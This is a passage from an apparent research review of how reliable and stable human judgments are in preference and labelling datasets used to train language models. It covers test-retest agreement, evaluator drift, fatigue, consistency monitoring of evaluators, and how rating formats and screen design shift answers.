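Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train a translation system on human judgments. They first measured how reliable the judgments were, because an earlier attempt using 148,000 star ratings from users of an e-commerce site had produced disappointing results, and unreliable ratings were the suspected cause.

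The study used two systems, one of them adapted to TED talks, to translate German sentences from such talks into English. It kept 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed in quality according to an automatic measure. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Fourteen students saw them in pairs and picked the better one or "no preference". All were fluent in both languages, and none saw a correct translation to compare against.

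In the pairwise task, 100 of the 400 pairs appeared twice, for a total of 500 judgments. The researchers shuffled these into five sections of 100, each with 60 pairs that appeared only once and 40 that also appeared in another section. The five-point task had the same structure, with 200 of the 800 translations appearing twice.

The table gives the results as Krippendorff's alpha. "Standardized" scores are adjusted for each student's average and spread, so that harsh and generous markers can be compared.

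| Judgments included | Same student, two occasions (mean) | Different students |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scores | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Five-point scores, standardized | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Standardized scores, 8 most consistent students | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise choices, 5 most consistent students | 0.73 | 0.39 |

If the two translations were equally popular and nobody used "no preference", an alpha of 0.51 would mean that a student gave the same answer twice about 75 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, two different students would agree about 62 percent of the time. The students were far from consistent with themselves, even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed in quality.

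The students who made pairwise choices looked more consistent than those who gave scores, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Consistency varied widely among students (the standard deviation was about 0.2 in both groups), and there were so few of them that the true advantage of pairwise choices could be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.26. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that seeing two translations together may give people more to base a judgment on, but this experiment was too small to confirm this.

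Removing inconsistent students raised agreement among those who remained. For standardized scores, dropping everyone with a test-retest alpha below 0.49 left eight students, and agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.51. For pairwise choices, a cut-off of 0.66 left five students, and agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.39. Dropping the translations with the most varied answers also raised agreement, to 0.32 for standardized scores and 0.35 for pairwise choices.

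Looking back in 2020, Kreutzer and colleagues used the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 to argue that the supposed advantage of pairwise choices had proved false for translation. That is a strong conclusion to draw from groups of eight and five people, selected with different cut-offs. Before any filtering, agreement between students was almost the same for both formats.

Filtering evaluators for consistency would keep both Ana, who always wants the blunt letter, and Ben, who always wants the polite one, unlike hiring for agreement with the researchers. But a consistency filter can still change the average opinion. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who scored similar prompts inconsistently also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, so removing them would make the average rating more severe.

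A model could still learn from the students' judgments. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a reward model on the five-point scores for just 800 translations and used it to improve their translation system by more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation.

### Chat replies judged again after three days

The 68 percent figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like it when an assistant uses what it knows about them. Participants supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT, along with personal details and recent events. For each question, they compared two replies from the same model, one written with access to those details and one without. They rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

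Ten of the 87 participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons.

| First answer | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Ouyang and colleagues' evaluators had to infer what a user wanted, and a different guess on a second reading could change their judgment. That source of inconsistency should have been much weaker here, because these people were judging answers to their own questions.

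The comparisons were probably also easier than average. A language model had screened 100 candidate pairs per person and kept the 15 in which the personal details made the largest difference. And in all 75 retested cases, the person had first preferred one side rather than calling the pair a tie.

Someone who switched from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, even though that is a small change. Ties made up 18 percent of the judgments in the main dataset. At that tie rate, a person answering at random would choose the originally preferred response again only 41 percent of the time, so 68 percent consistency gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.46. With only two options and no ties, the same 68 percent would give 0.36.

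The usual approximation for a 95 percent confidence interval is

0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 75) = 0.68 ± 0.106

or about 57 to 79 percent. If every comparison had the same choice probability, and ignoring ties, the low end would mean that people pick their favoured reply 69 percent of the time and the high end 88 percent. Someone at the low end is close to guessing on many pairs, while someone at the high end has a fairly firm preference.

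Even that interval is too narrow, because it is only valid if the 75 answers are independent, and they came from just ten people. If some people are more consistent than others, results from the same person will be correlated. A modest correlation of 0.1 would widen the interval to about 54 to 82 percent. Narrowing it to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 335 independent repeats.

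The difference in consistency between strong and slight preferences is even less certain. It is 15 points, with an interval from −7 to 37, so these data can't rule out that slight preferences are just as stable. That would be odd, since people presumably say "slightly" when they find the choice close. But the researchers cited the low consistency of slight preferences as their reason for excluding them when they built and tested their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 comparisons in which someone had picked a side. Stiennon and colleagues' results suggest caution about this exclusion, because their reward model got worse when they dropped low-confidence answers.

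The final reward model predicted 72.8 percent of the remaining choices, almost the same as the 73.9 percent rate at which people repeated their strong preferences. A perfect predictor can beat that repeat rate, because a person's second answer contains noise of its own. If people chose their favoured reply with the same probability on every strong preference, that probability would be about 85 percent, and a predictor that always named the favoured reply would be right 85 percent of the time. If they were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the limit would be 74 percent. The retest can't show which is closer to the truth, so the model may have had a lot of room to improve or almost none.

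### Repeated ratings and labels

Most other repeated judgments come from related tasks rather than preference comparisons. They show how consistent people are in those tasks, but not how often people change their minds about which answer is better.

In Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, 16 crowdworkers labelled 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. They decided whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, whether one statement followed from another, and whether a word referred to something. Workers repeated their own earlier label 74.2 percent of the time, ranging from 69.2 percent for sentiment to 80.5 percent for whether a word referred to something. Different workers agreed with each other 66.7 percent of the time. The researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary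 ones.

The inconsistency was spread across the workers rather than coming from a careless few. The least consistent person matched their own labels 67.5 percent of the time and the most consistent 81.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points across workers. With 200 texts each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. Removing the worst performers, which helped a lot in the translation study, would have helped little here.

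Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to explain why people disagree by measuring how often they agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. If each person answers consistently but people differ from each other, the question may be a matter of opinion. If people also contradict themselves, the text may be ambiguous or the task too hard. To test this, two language researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their categories showed no significant relationship to the agreement figures, and on one task the two researchers agreed with each other hardly more often than expected by chance.

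In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (Sanders, Kriz and colleagues, 2022), people rated from 0 to 100 percent how confident they were that a frame came from a video of a particular event, such as a wedding. Five months later, five of the most active raters scored 60 of their images again. The correlation between their old and new scores averaged 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different people. This was a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the images, so it would still have been perfect if a rater had become ten points less confident about every image.

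The similarity ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* are less steady than they look. Eight people each rated three pairs a second time, giving 24 repeats for each kind of rating. They gave exactly the same score in 16 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Every repeat was within one point of the original score, but this is weak evidence of consistency on a five-point scale, since even different people were that close 78 to 84 percent of the time. The repeats also came in the same round, sometimes after only 12 other items, so people may have remembered some of them. And with only 24 repeats, the true rate of larger changes could still be about 12 percent even though none occurred.

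The lowest consistency comes from a single expert. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), the expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions were fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity can't explain the changes. Often the expert assigned much the same sequence of functions but started each one a step earlier or later.

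The result suggests that someone can see the same things in a text on two occasions and interpret them differently. But one reader of three myths is thin evidence, and naming a function is different from choosing the better answer. An evaluator might spot the same two faults in a pair of summaries each time but change their mind about which is worse. If so, that would be another reason to ask for descriptions of faults, as Ziegler and colleagues suggested.

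| Source | Judgment | People | Interval | Same person | Different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferences** | | | | | |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) | Better of two translations | 14 | Another section of the task | Alpha 0.51 | Alpha 0.24 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Better of two chat replies | 10 | 3 days | 68.0% | |
| **Ratings and labels** | | | | | |
| Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) | Quality of a translation, 1 to 5 | 16 | Another section of the task | Alpha 0.40 | Alpha 0.23 |
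| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Similarity of two responses, 1 to 5 | 8 | At least 12 items | 67–79% exact | Alpha 0.33–0.61 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Labels for short texts | 16 | 2 weeks | 74.2% | 66.7% |
| Sanders and colleagues | Confidence about an image, 0 to 100 | 5 | 5 months | Correlation 0.79 | Correlation 0.67 |
| Shvets | Functions of story segments | 1 | 5 weeks to 10 months | Kappa 0.17–0.29 | |

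### Using repeats to check on evaluators

Companies that buy preference data want to know whether evaluators are paying attention. They usually have an expert check a sample of the work, but a careful evaluator may disagree with the expert because their preferences differ. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes self-consistency monitoring, in which the company adds duplicate items to an evaluator's queue and counts how often the evaluator's two answers match.

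In their model, an evaluator pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and tosses a coin on the rest. Even an attentive evaluator sometimes changes an answer, and the model sets the probability of that at δ/2. The probability of giving the same answer twice is then

P(same answer) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

An evaluator who always guesses matches half the time. One who always pays attention and never wavers matches every time.

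Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 of an evaluator's answers to separate careful work from careless work reasonably well, even under ideal conditions. The number is high because many of the pairs are close calls, on which careful and careless evaluators give similar answers. In their simulations, self-consistency monitoring usually needed fewer items. But they generated the repeated answers from the formula above instead of collecting them from real people, and their main examples assume that attentive evaluators almost never change their answers (δ = 0.02).

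The number of repeats depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose a company wants to distinguish a fully attentive evaluator from one who guesses on a fifth of comparisons, and it wants the chance of failing the first and the chance of passing the second to add up to about 10 percent. Under Liu and colleagues' model, it would need roughly these numbers of repeats per evaluator:

| Attentive evaluator gives the same answer | Evaluator who guesses on a fifth gives the same answer | Repeats needed |
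|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 50 |
| 90% | 82% | 200 |
| 68% | 64% | 1,900 |

The last row uses the figure from the chat study. If those ten people were paying full attention, self-consistency monitoring would be prohibitively expensive for the kind of comparisons they judged. If attentive people instead match themselves 99 percent of the time, the participants were paying attention to only 37 percent of the comparisons. The match rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, because η and δ affect it in the same way. A company that assumes a small δ could penalize careful evaluators because it gave them hard comparisons.

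Liu and colleagues also analyse contracts that tie an evaluator's pay to the match rate. Such contracts would discourage random clicking, but they would also reward evaluators for following simple rules. An evaluator who always picks the longer answer will match on nearly every duplicate without reading the answers, and a reward model trained on those choices will learn to favour length.

Measuring the consistency of a whole group of evaluators takes far fewer repeats than measuring that of each member. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including a small set of repeated items in preference datasets for this purpose. Estimating a group's consistency to within five points takes about 335 repeats, which would be less than 1 percent of a dataset of 50,000 comparisons. However, the developer would have to spread them over many evaluators and many kinds of prompt.

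## Do evaluators' standards drift over weeks and months?

Evaluators' standards drift in some labelling tasks, but there is little evidence either way for preference comparisons. OpenAI researchers checked for drift in their summarization project and reported none, though their check would have missed several kinds. In other studies, some of the apparent drift may come from fatigue, training or how researchers scheduled the work.

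### How to tell drift from noise

Suppose Ana judges 100 pairs of rent letters in March and the same pairs in May, and each pair has one blunt letter and one polite one. She gives the same answer on 70 pairs. The other 30 could have changed in two very different ways:

| | Blunt to polite | Polite to blunt |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | 16 | 14 |
| Mostly drift | 26 | 4 |

Her test-retest agreement is 70 percent in both cases, but the direction of her changes can separate noise from drift. If Ana picks the blunt letter with probability p on both occasions, she switches from blunt to polite with probability p(1 − p) and from polite to blunt with probability (1 − p)p, which are equal for any p. If the probability moves from p1 in March to p2 in May, the two become p1(1 − p2) and (1 − p1)p2, which differ by p1 − p2. In the second row of the table, 22 more answers changed from blunt to polite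 than from polite to blunt, so Ana's average probability of choosing the blunt letter fell by about 22 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. It ignores the answers that stayed the same and treats each change as a coin toss. By chance alone, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 14 would happen 86 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 26 to 4 about six times in 100,000.

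The researcher has to count changes by a trait of the letters, such as politeness, and not by their position on the screen. If the software shuffles the letters, even a strong drift towards politeness will produce about as many changes from left to right as from right to left. The researcher also can't choose which pairs to repeat based on Ana's first answers. If she only repeats the pairs where she chose the blunt letter, every change will be towards the polite one, even if all the changes are noise.

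### Repeats have to span the gap

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in research papers. Two of the authors, A1 and A2, read 1,000 sentences containing it and marked each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing whether the sentence came from 2019 or 2026. They worked in two batches on different days, and 40 early sentences in each batch were repeated later in disguised form.

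A1 kept the same label on 61 of the 80 repeats and A2 on 67. A1 changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, a nearly even split. A2 changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it. McNemar's test gives p = 0.5 for A2, the lowest value possible with only two changes. A result below the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least six changes, all in the same direction.

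A2's standards may have changed anyway. A2 found 5.6 percent of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second. The repeats couldn't reveal a shift between batches, because each one appeared in the same batch as its original, and A2's rate was flat within each batch.

The batches contained different sentences, so the second could simply have been more annoying. A1's rate hardly moved, which counts against that, but only weakly, because A1 and A2 seldom objected to the same sentences. It could also be chance (p = 0.07 for the trend across A2's whole labelling order). In a third set, which they labelled some time later, the two moved in opposite directions:

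| Share of 2026 uses marked annoying | First batch | Second batch | Later set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 11.5% | 11.6% | 17.9% |
| A2 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

People may not be good judges of their own drift. A1 felt that the phrase grew more irritating with every encounter, but A1's rate did not rise within the first two batches.

Drift did little harm to the study's main comparison because the 2019 and 2026 sentences came in random order, so any change in standards affected both. Random ordering also works for preference data. If evaluators instead judge an old model in March and a new one in May, a change in their standards will look like a difference between the models.

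### What OpenAI's summarization teams saw

Ziegler's team at OpenAI first asked evaluators to score outputs from 1 to 10. The team reports that these scores tended to drift during training as evaluators adjusted to the changing model's outputs, but gives no figures. This probably happens because evaluators compare each output with the others they see, so a summary that earns a 7 when most are poor may earn a 5 once most are good. A developer who relied on such scores could conclude that a model had stopped improving when its evaluators had only become stricter.

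The team switched to asking which output was best. Comparisons aren't affected if an evaluator becomes equally stricter about every output, but they are affected if she starts to value different qualities. If Ana grows tired of bluntness, her opinion of the blunt letter falls more than her opinion of the polite one, and she can switch from preferring the blunt letter to preferring the polite one.

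Stiennon and colleagues worried about that second kind, which they called "labeler drift". They kept hiring new evaluators, and the existing ones were gaining practice. So in most batches they included comparisons between a human-written summary and one from their supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate such summaries. If the share of evaluators preferring the human-written summary changed from batch to batch, standards were probably changing too. They found that this share stayed roughly constant, within noise, but didn't publish the rates.

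This check can detect a group-wide change in how much evaluators care about a quality that differs between the two kinds of summary. For instance, if the baseline made more factual errors, evaluators who became stricter about accuracy would choose the human-written summary more often. But if both kinds had the same tone, a new concern with tone would not change that rate. The rate would also stay the same if half the evaluators came to prefer detail and the other half brevity.

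The comparison also changed during the project, because the training data pair human-written summaries with outputs from several successive baseline models. The first had 750 million parameters and the later ones had at least 1.3 billion. If the later models were better, evaluators with fixed standards should have chosen the human-written summary less often. A constant rate of choosing it could then mean that their standards had shifted in favor of human-written summaries.

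The training data contain 438 comparisons of human-written summaries with the third baseline's summaries, and 1,335 with the fourth baseline's. With samples of that size, the difference between two rates has a margin of error of about five points, so a smaller drift would be hard to distinguish from noise.

The result also comes from a closely managed group, and evaluators who work alone for months may behave differently.

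Showing the same evaluators identical pairs weeks apart would be a more sensitive check. If people repeat their choices 68 percent of the time, as in the three-day chat study, a project would need about 250 repeated pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point shift, and about 1,000 for a five-point shift.

### Learning on the job

Some drift happens because evaluators learn as they work. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again from scratch.

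The total number of technique labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but people kept only about 65 percent of their original labels. "Labeling" rose by 46.4 percent and "Liking" fell by 25.2 percent, and the most common substitution was from "Liking" to "Labeling". For every 100 "Liking" labels in the first round, people kept about 41, dropped 59 and added 34 new ones. The labels were noisy, with a net shift away from "Liking", but among 20 techniques a few would shift that far by chance.

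The clearest one-way change is in how people described the consequences of giving in to the influence. In the second round, 335 descriptions had moved towards calling the consequences possible, and only 74 towards calling them certain. Noise would have produced roughly equal numbers.

Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that people became more competent. Language models given the later labels as examples predicted the middle-phase labels slightly better than models given the earlier labels, with a similarity score of 0.536 against 0.521. But the middle-phase and later labels both came after practice and a question-and-answer session about the task, so they would match better even if people's standards had changed and then settled without improving. Agreement between people barely rose, from an alpha of 0.319 to 0.327, although everyone became more confident. If they had all been learning the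 same correct standard, agreement should have risen more.

In the phrase study, A1 reported noticing patterns that had not stood out at first, and the labels support this. Sentences with "we" as their subject made up 17 percent of the uses that annoyed A1 in the first batch and 41 percent in the second, while their share of the legitimate uses stayed at 12 to 13 percent. A1's overall rate of annoyance was the same in both batches, so a check like Stiennon's would have missed the change. The researchers found this pattern while scanning hundreds of others, which makes it less convincing, but it also appeared in the later set.

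Shankar and colleagues named this kind of change "criteria drift" in 2024, noting that people need criteria to judge outputs but discover those criteria partly through judging. Similarly, OpenAI's instructions for comparing summaries listed qualities such as accuracy and clarity in rough order of importance, and told evaluators that they would learn how to trade them off through practice and feedback. Even a careful evaluator's first few hundred comparisons may therefore reflect different priorities from the next few thousand.

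Improvements in the models could add to the effect. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite psychological research in which people widened a category as examples of it became rare, even when they had been warned. If serious errors become rare in a model's answers, evaluators may start treating minor ones as serious.

### Agreement that fell as the gap grew

The most dramatic figures on time come from Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The researchers grouped the tweets by how much time passed between the first student's label and the last student's:

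| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

These figures measure agreement between people, and nobody labelled the same tweet twice, so we cannot conclude from them that the students' standards drifted from day to day. Several other things also changed along with the time gap.

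The biggest problem with this comparison is that the under-a-minute group probably comes mostly from early batches and the over-a-day group mostly from late ones. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. Kappa also fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. That 32-point fall is almost as large as the 33-point fall in the table, so some other problem with the later batches could explain nearly all of the difference between the groups. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would be a fairer test.

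Workload may be one reason agreement fell. The fifth batch, where agreement dropped most sharply, coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Busy students may have spread out their work and paid less attention. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and took this as a sign of working on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weak evidence, because labels in random order, with the dataset's overall mix of positive, negative and neutral, would give an average run of 1.6.

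The kappa of 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other needs a separate explanation. The students typically spent between 9 and 20 seconds on a tweet. If they saw the tweets in the same order, they had to be within about three to six tweets of each other to label the same one within a minute, and this happened 901 times. People working separately would soon drift further apart than that, so the students may well have been sitting together. The software hid their labels from each other, and there is no direct evidence that they conferred, but even a few remarks about hard cases would raise agreement. Conferring also fits the pattern of decline better than changing standards do. Kappa falls from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap passes a minute, then stays there for gaps of up to a day. A gradual change in standards would be unlikely to cause most of the decline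 in the first few minutes.

### Tired evaluators

Judgments can also change within a single session. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which people sorted small images into categories such as "cat" and "truck". They found nine people who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their session. They selected these people because their accuracy fell, and some drops that large happen by chance. Someone with a constant 90 percent chance of labeling each image correctly, and 100 images in each half, would show a drop of ten points or more in about one session in 100.

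Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. This could be noise, if tired readers made more mistakes of every kind, or drift, if they became quicker to suspect cancer. We would also need to know whether they caught more or fewer cancers late in the morning to tell which it was.

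Both examples have right answers, so they show lost accuracy, and fatigue's effect on preferences is less clear. A tired evaluator might guess more, which can look like drift. Suppose Ana chooses the blunt letter over the polite one 75 percent of the time when fresh and 60 percent when tired. If she judges 100 pairs fresh and then again tired, about 30 answers will change from blunt to polite and 15 from polite to blunt, even though she doesn't like politeness any more than before. Researchers can distinguish guessing from a change in taste by including pairs where she usually prefers the polite letter. On those pairs, more guessing would move her answers towards blunt, while a new liking for politeness would move them further towards polite.

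Fatigue could also lead people to take shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer. That would be real drift, and it would leave a consistent bias in the data.

### Changes that everyone shares

Across many evaluators, these changes average out if people change in different directions, as A1 and A2 seem to have done, but not if something moves everyone the same way.

Suppose each evaluator perceives the gap in quality between two letters as

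perceived gap = true gap + c + e

where c is a change that all the evaluators share and e is an error that differs from person to person. Averaging over n independent evaluators divides the typical size of e by √n and leaves c untouched. If e is typically 1 point and c is 0.3, the individual errors leave an uncertainty of 0.33 points with nine evaluators and 0.03 with 900. The shared change is 0.3 points in both cases. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it would turn an even choice between two equally good letters into a 57 percent preference for one of them.

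If the change c varies from day to day, because of the weather or the news, spreading the work over many days will average it out too. But if it lasts as long as the project, it can't be detected from the data. The Setswana students shared an exam calendar, and evaluators on a large project may share a deadline or a set of guidelines, or may all have spent months reading the same model's prose.

For preference data, the idea that evaluators' shared states bias their choices is still a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured tiredness, mood or workload alongside repeated preference comparisons. A developer that staggers its hiring could test part of it by giving the same pairs to new evaluators and to people who have been on the project for months. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a consistent difference would suggest that the work had changed the veterans' standards. The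 test would miss a change that affected both groups equally, unless evaluators had also judged the same pairs months earlier.

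## How much do the question and the interface change the answer?

Changing the question or the interface has shifted people's answers by up to about 27 percentage points, though some changes had no measurable effect. The largest shifts occurred when people judged moves in a simple computer game. For chat replies, the best-known figure is a 60 percent disagreement rate, approximately, between ratings and choices, but most of that disagreement comes from ties, and different people gave the ratings and the choices.

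### Ratings against choices

An evaluator can score answers one at a time or choose between two. If preferences don't depend on the format, the answer with the higher score should also win the comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Some crowdworkers scored each reply on its own from 1 to 7, and others saw the replies in pairs and picked a winner or "equal". The researchers combined three people's answers in each format and checked whether the scores and the choices produced the same winner.

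The two formats gave the same result for 40.6 percent of pairs, so they disagreed on about 60 percent. They produced opposite winners for only 14.2 percent of all pairs. For the other 45 percent, one format gave a tie and the other a winner.

Scores produce ties easily. About 80 percent of the scores were above 4, so most replies got a 5, 6 or 7. Two replies that both deserve a 6 will tie, even if everyone would pick the same one when forced to choose. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people, they averaged three people's scores and rounded to a whole number, which hides more small differences.

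The comparison also mixes up formats and people, because 13 workers gave the ratings and 13 others made the choices. Bansal and colleagues' own data give an idea of how much this matters. They compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Scored the same way, the agreement between ratings and choices is

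40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1 percent

So choices matched ratings about as well as they matched other people's choices. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the comparison between formats combined three people's answers for each format. That should remove some noise, so the agreement would probably have been higher if the format made no difference. The format may therefore have a real effect, but a much smaller one than the headline suggests.

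Bansal and colleagues also had people score two replies side by side. These scores disagreed with the scores for single replies 58 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two replies together, but ties and differences between people could produce a similar figure.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science use both formats to judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. Each student scored about 80 replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the same replies in pairs, with "none" as an option.

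| | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the two formats | Different people | The same people |
| Same result in both | 40.6% | 60% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 28% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 12% |

Bansal and colleagues' two groups, each using a different format, disagreed on 34 percent of the pairs where both picked a winner. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students contradicted their own earlier choices on somewhere between 17 and 23 percent, depending on how many pairs they tied both times.

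Those contradictions aren't all due to the format, because people also change their answers when the same question is repeated in the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't test this, so their study can't separate the effect of switching formats from ordinary inconsistency. In Kreutzer and colleagues' study, translation students who repeated pairwise choices had an alpha of 0.51. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who switched formats, had a weighted kappa of 0.50. The materials and statistics differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that switching formats reduces consistency much more than repeating the question does.

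Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things, because the items on which people strongly disagreed in one format were mostly not the ones on which they disagreed in the other. But only two people judged each item, so whether they disagreed was partly luck. We would also expect low overlap if both formats measured the same thing noisily.

The format might still affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both from the language model GPT-3.5. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 replies to each of 553 new prompts, and people compared the picks with replies from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate over unselected replies.

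| How people judged the replies | Reward model trained on choices | Reward model trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +11.2 points | +5.3 points |
| By scoring | +4.3 points | +5.0 points |

The reward model trained on the same format people judged in had the higher win rate in both cases. However, the margin of error for the difference between two such win rates is about five or six points, so the 5.9-point difference in the first row is borderline, and the 0.7-point difference in the second could easily be chance.

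### Changing the question and training the evaluator

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Each move subtracts at least one point, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants then compared pairs of paths, usually three moves long.

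Evaluators can sensibly judge a path by its partial return, which is the total points collected along it, or by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible play. Suppose one path collects a coin but leads away from the destination, while another leads straight towards the destination without collecting a coin. The first has the higher partial return, but the second has less regret.

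The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other. They displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen, trained people to calculate it, or changed only the question. This table shows the share of choices that matched the rule, first for the control group and then for the group they tried to steer.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
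|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the match with partial return by about ten points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made almost no difference, perhaps because people already judged the paths that way. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, rewording the question had no significant effect on how often people followed the intended rule.

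The ten-point effect is less certain than it looks because each group had only nine people, who made almost 50 choices each. The 95 percent interval would run from about 4 to 17 points if all the choices were independent, but from −5 to 26 if each person's choices were correlated at 0.1. The researchers also discarded 33 of the 60 participants for scoring poorly on a comprehension survey or preferring a path that ended in the worst outcome.

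Evaluators can give different answers to different questions without being inconsistent. Someone can prefer the path towards the destination and also think the path with the coin has the better immediate outcome. The result is still a warning for people who write instructions for evaluators, because "better" can mean several things and a small change in wording may lead evaluators to use a different meaning.

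Displaying a number had a larger effect, even though nobody told participants to use it. This part of the study is the closest to AI assistance, in which an evaluator sees extra information beside the outputs. But some of the 27-point rise for partial return may have come from differences in the pairs each group saw. Pairs in which one path ended early made up 46 percent of the comparisons in the group that saw partial return and 21 percent in the control group. The training experiment avoided this problem by using the same pairs in every group, and its rises were 22 points for partial return and 7 for regret.

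People can also learn to follow a rule they only partly agree with. In the new game, those trained on partial return followed it in 86 percent of their choices but rated their agreement with it at only 4.8 out of 7. Those trained on regret rated their agreement at 6.6 but followed it no more often than the control group. The regret group also found it harder to stay focused, and the researchers suspect calculating regret tired them out.

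Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not what people value. This distinction is fairly clear in their game because the researchers decided what everything was worth and taught it to the participants. No one has set such values for an evaluator comparing two letters, so training like OpenAI's could change what evaluators value as well as how they express it.

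These effects probably won't be the same size in chat data. The participants had no preferences of their own about delivery routes, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that most chat training uses single replies, for which the different rules mostly give the same result. They expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks, where the benefit of an assistant's good decision may appear only later.

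### The layout of the screen

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, redesigned the screen on which six of Google's in-house evaluators judged summaries. They interviewed the evaluators, who had used the old version for six months, about what annoyed them. The new version had more readable text and let the evaluators click a word to highlight it everywhere in the article and the summaries.

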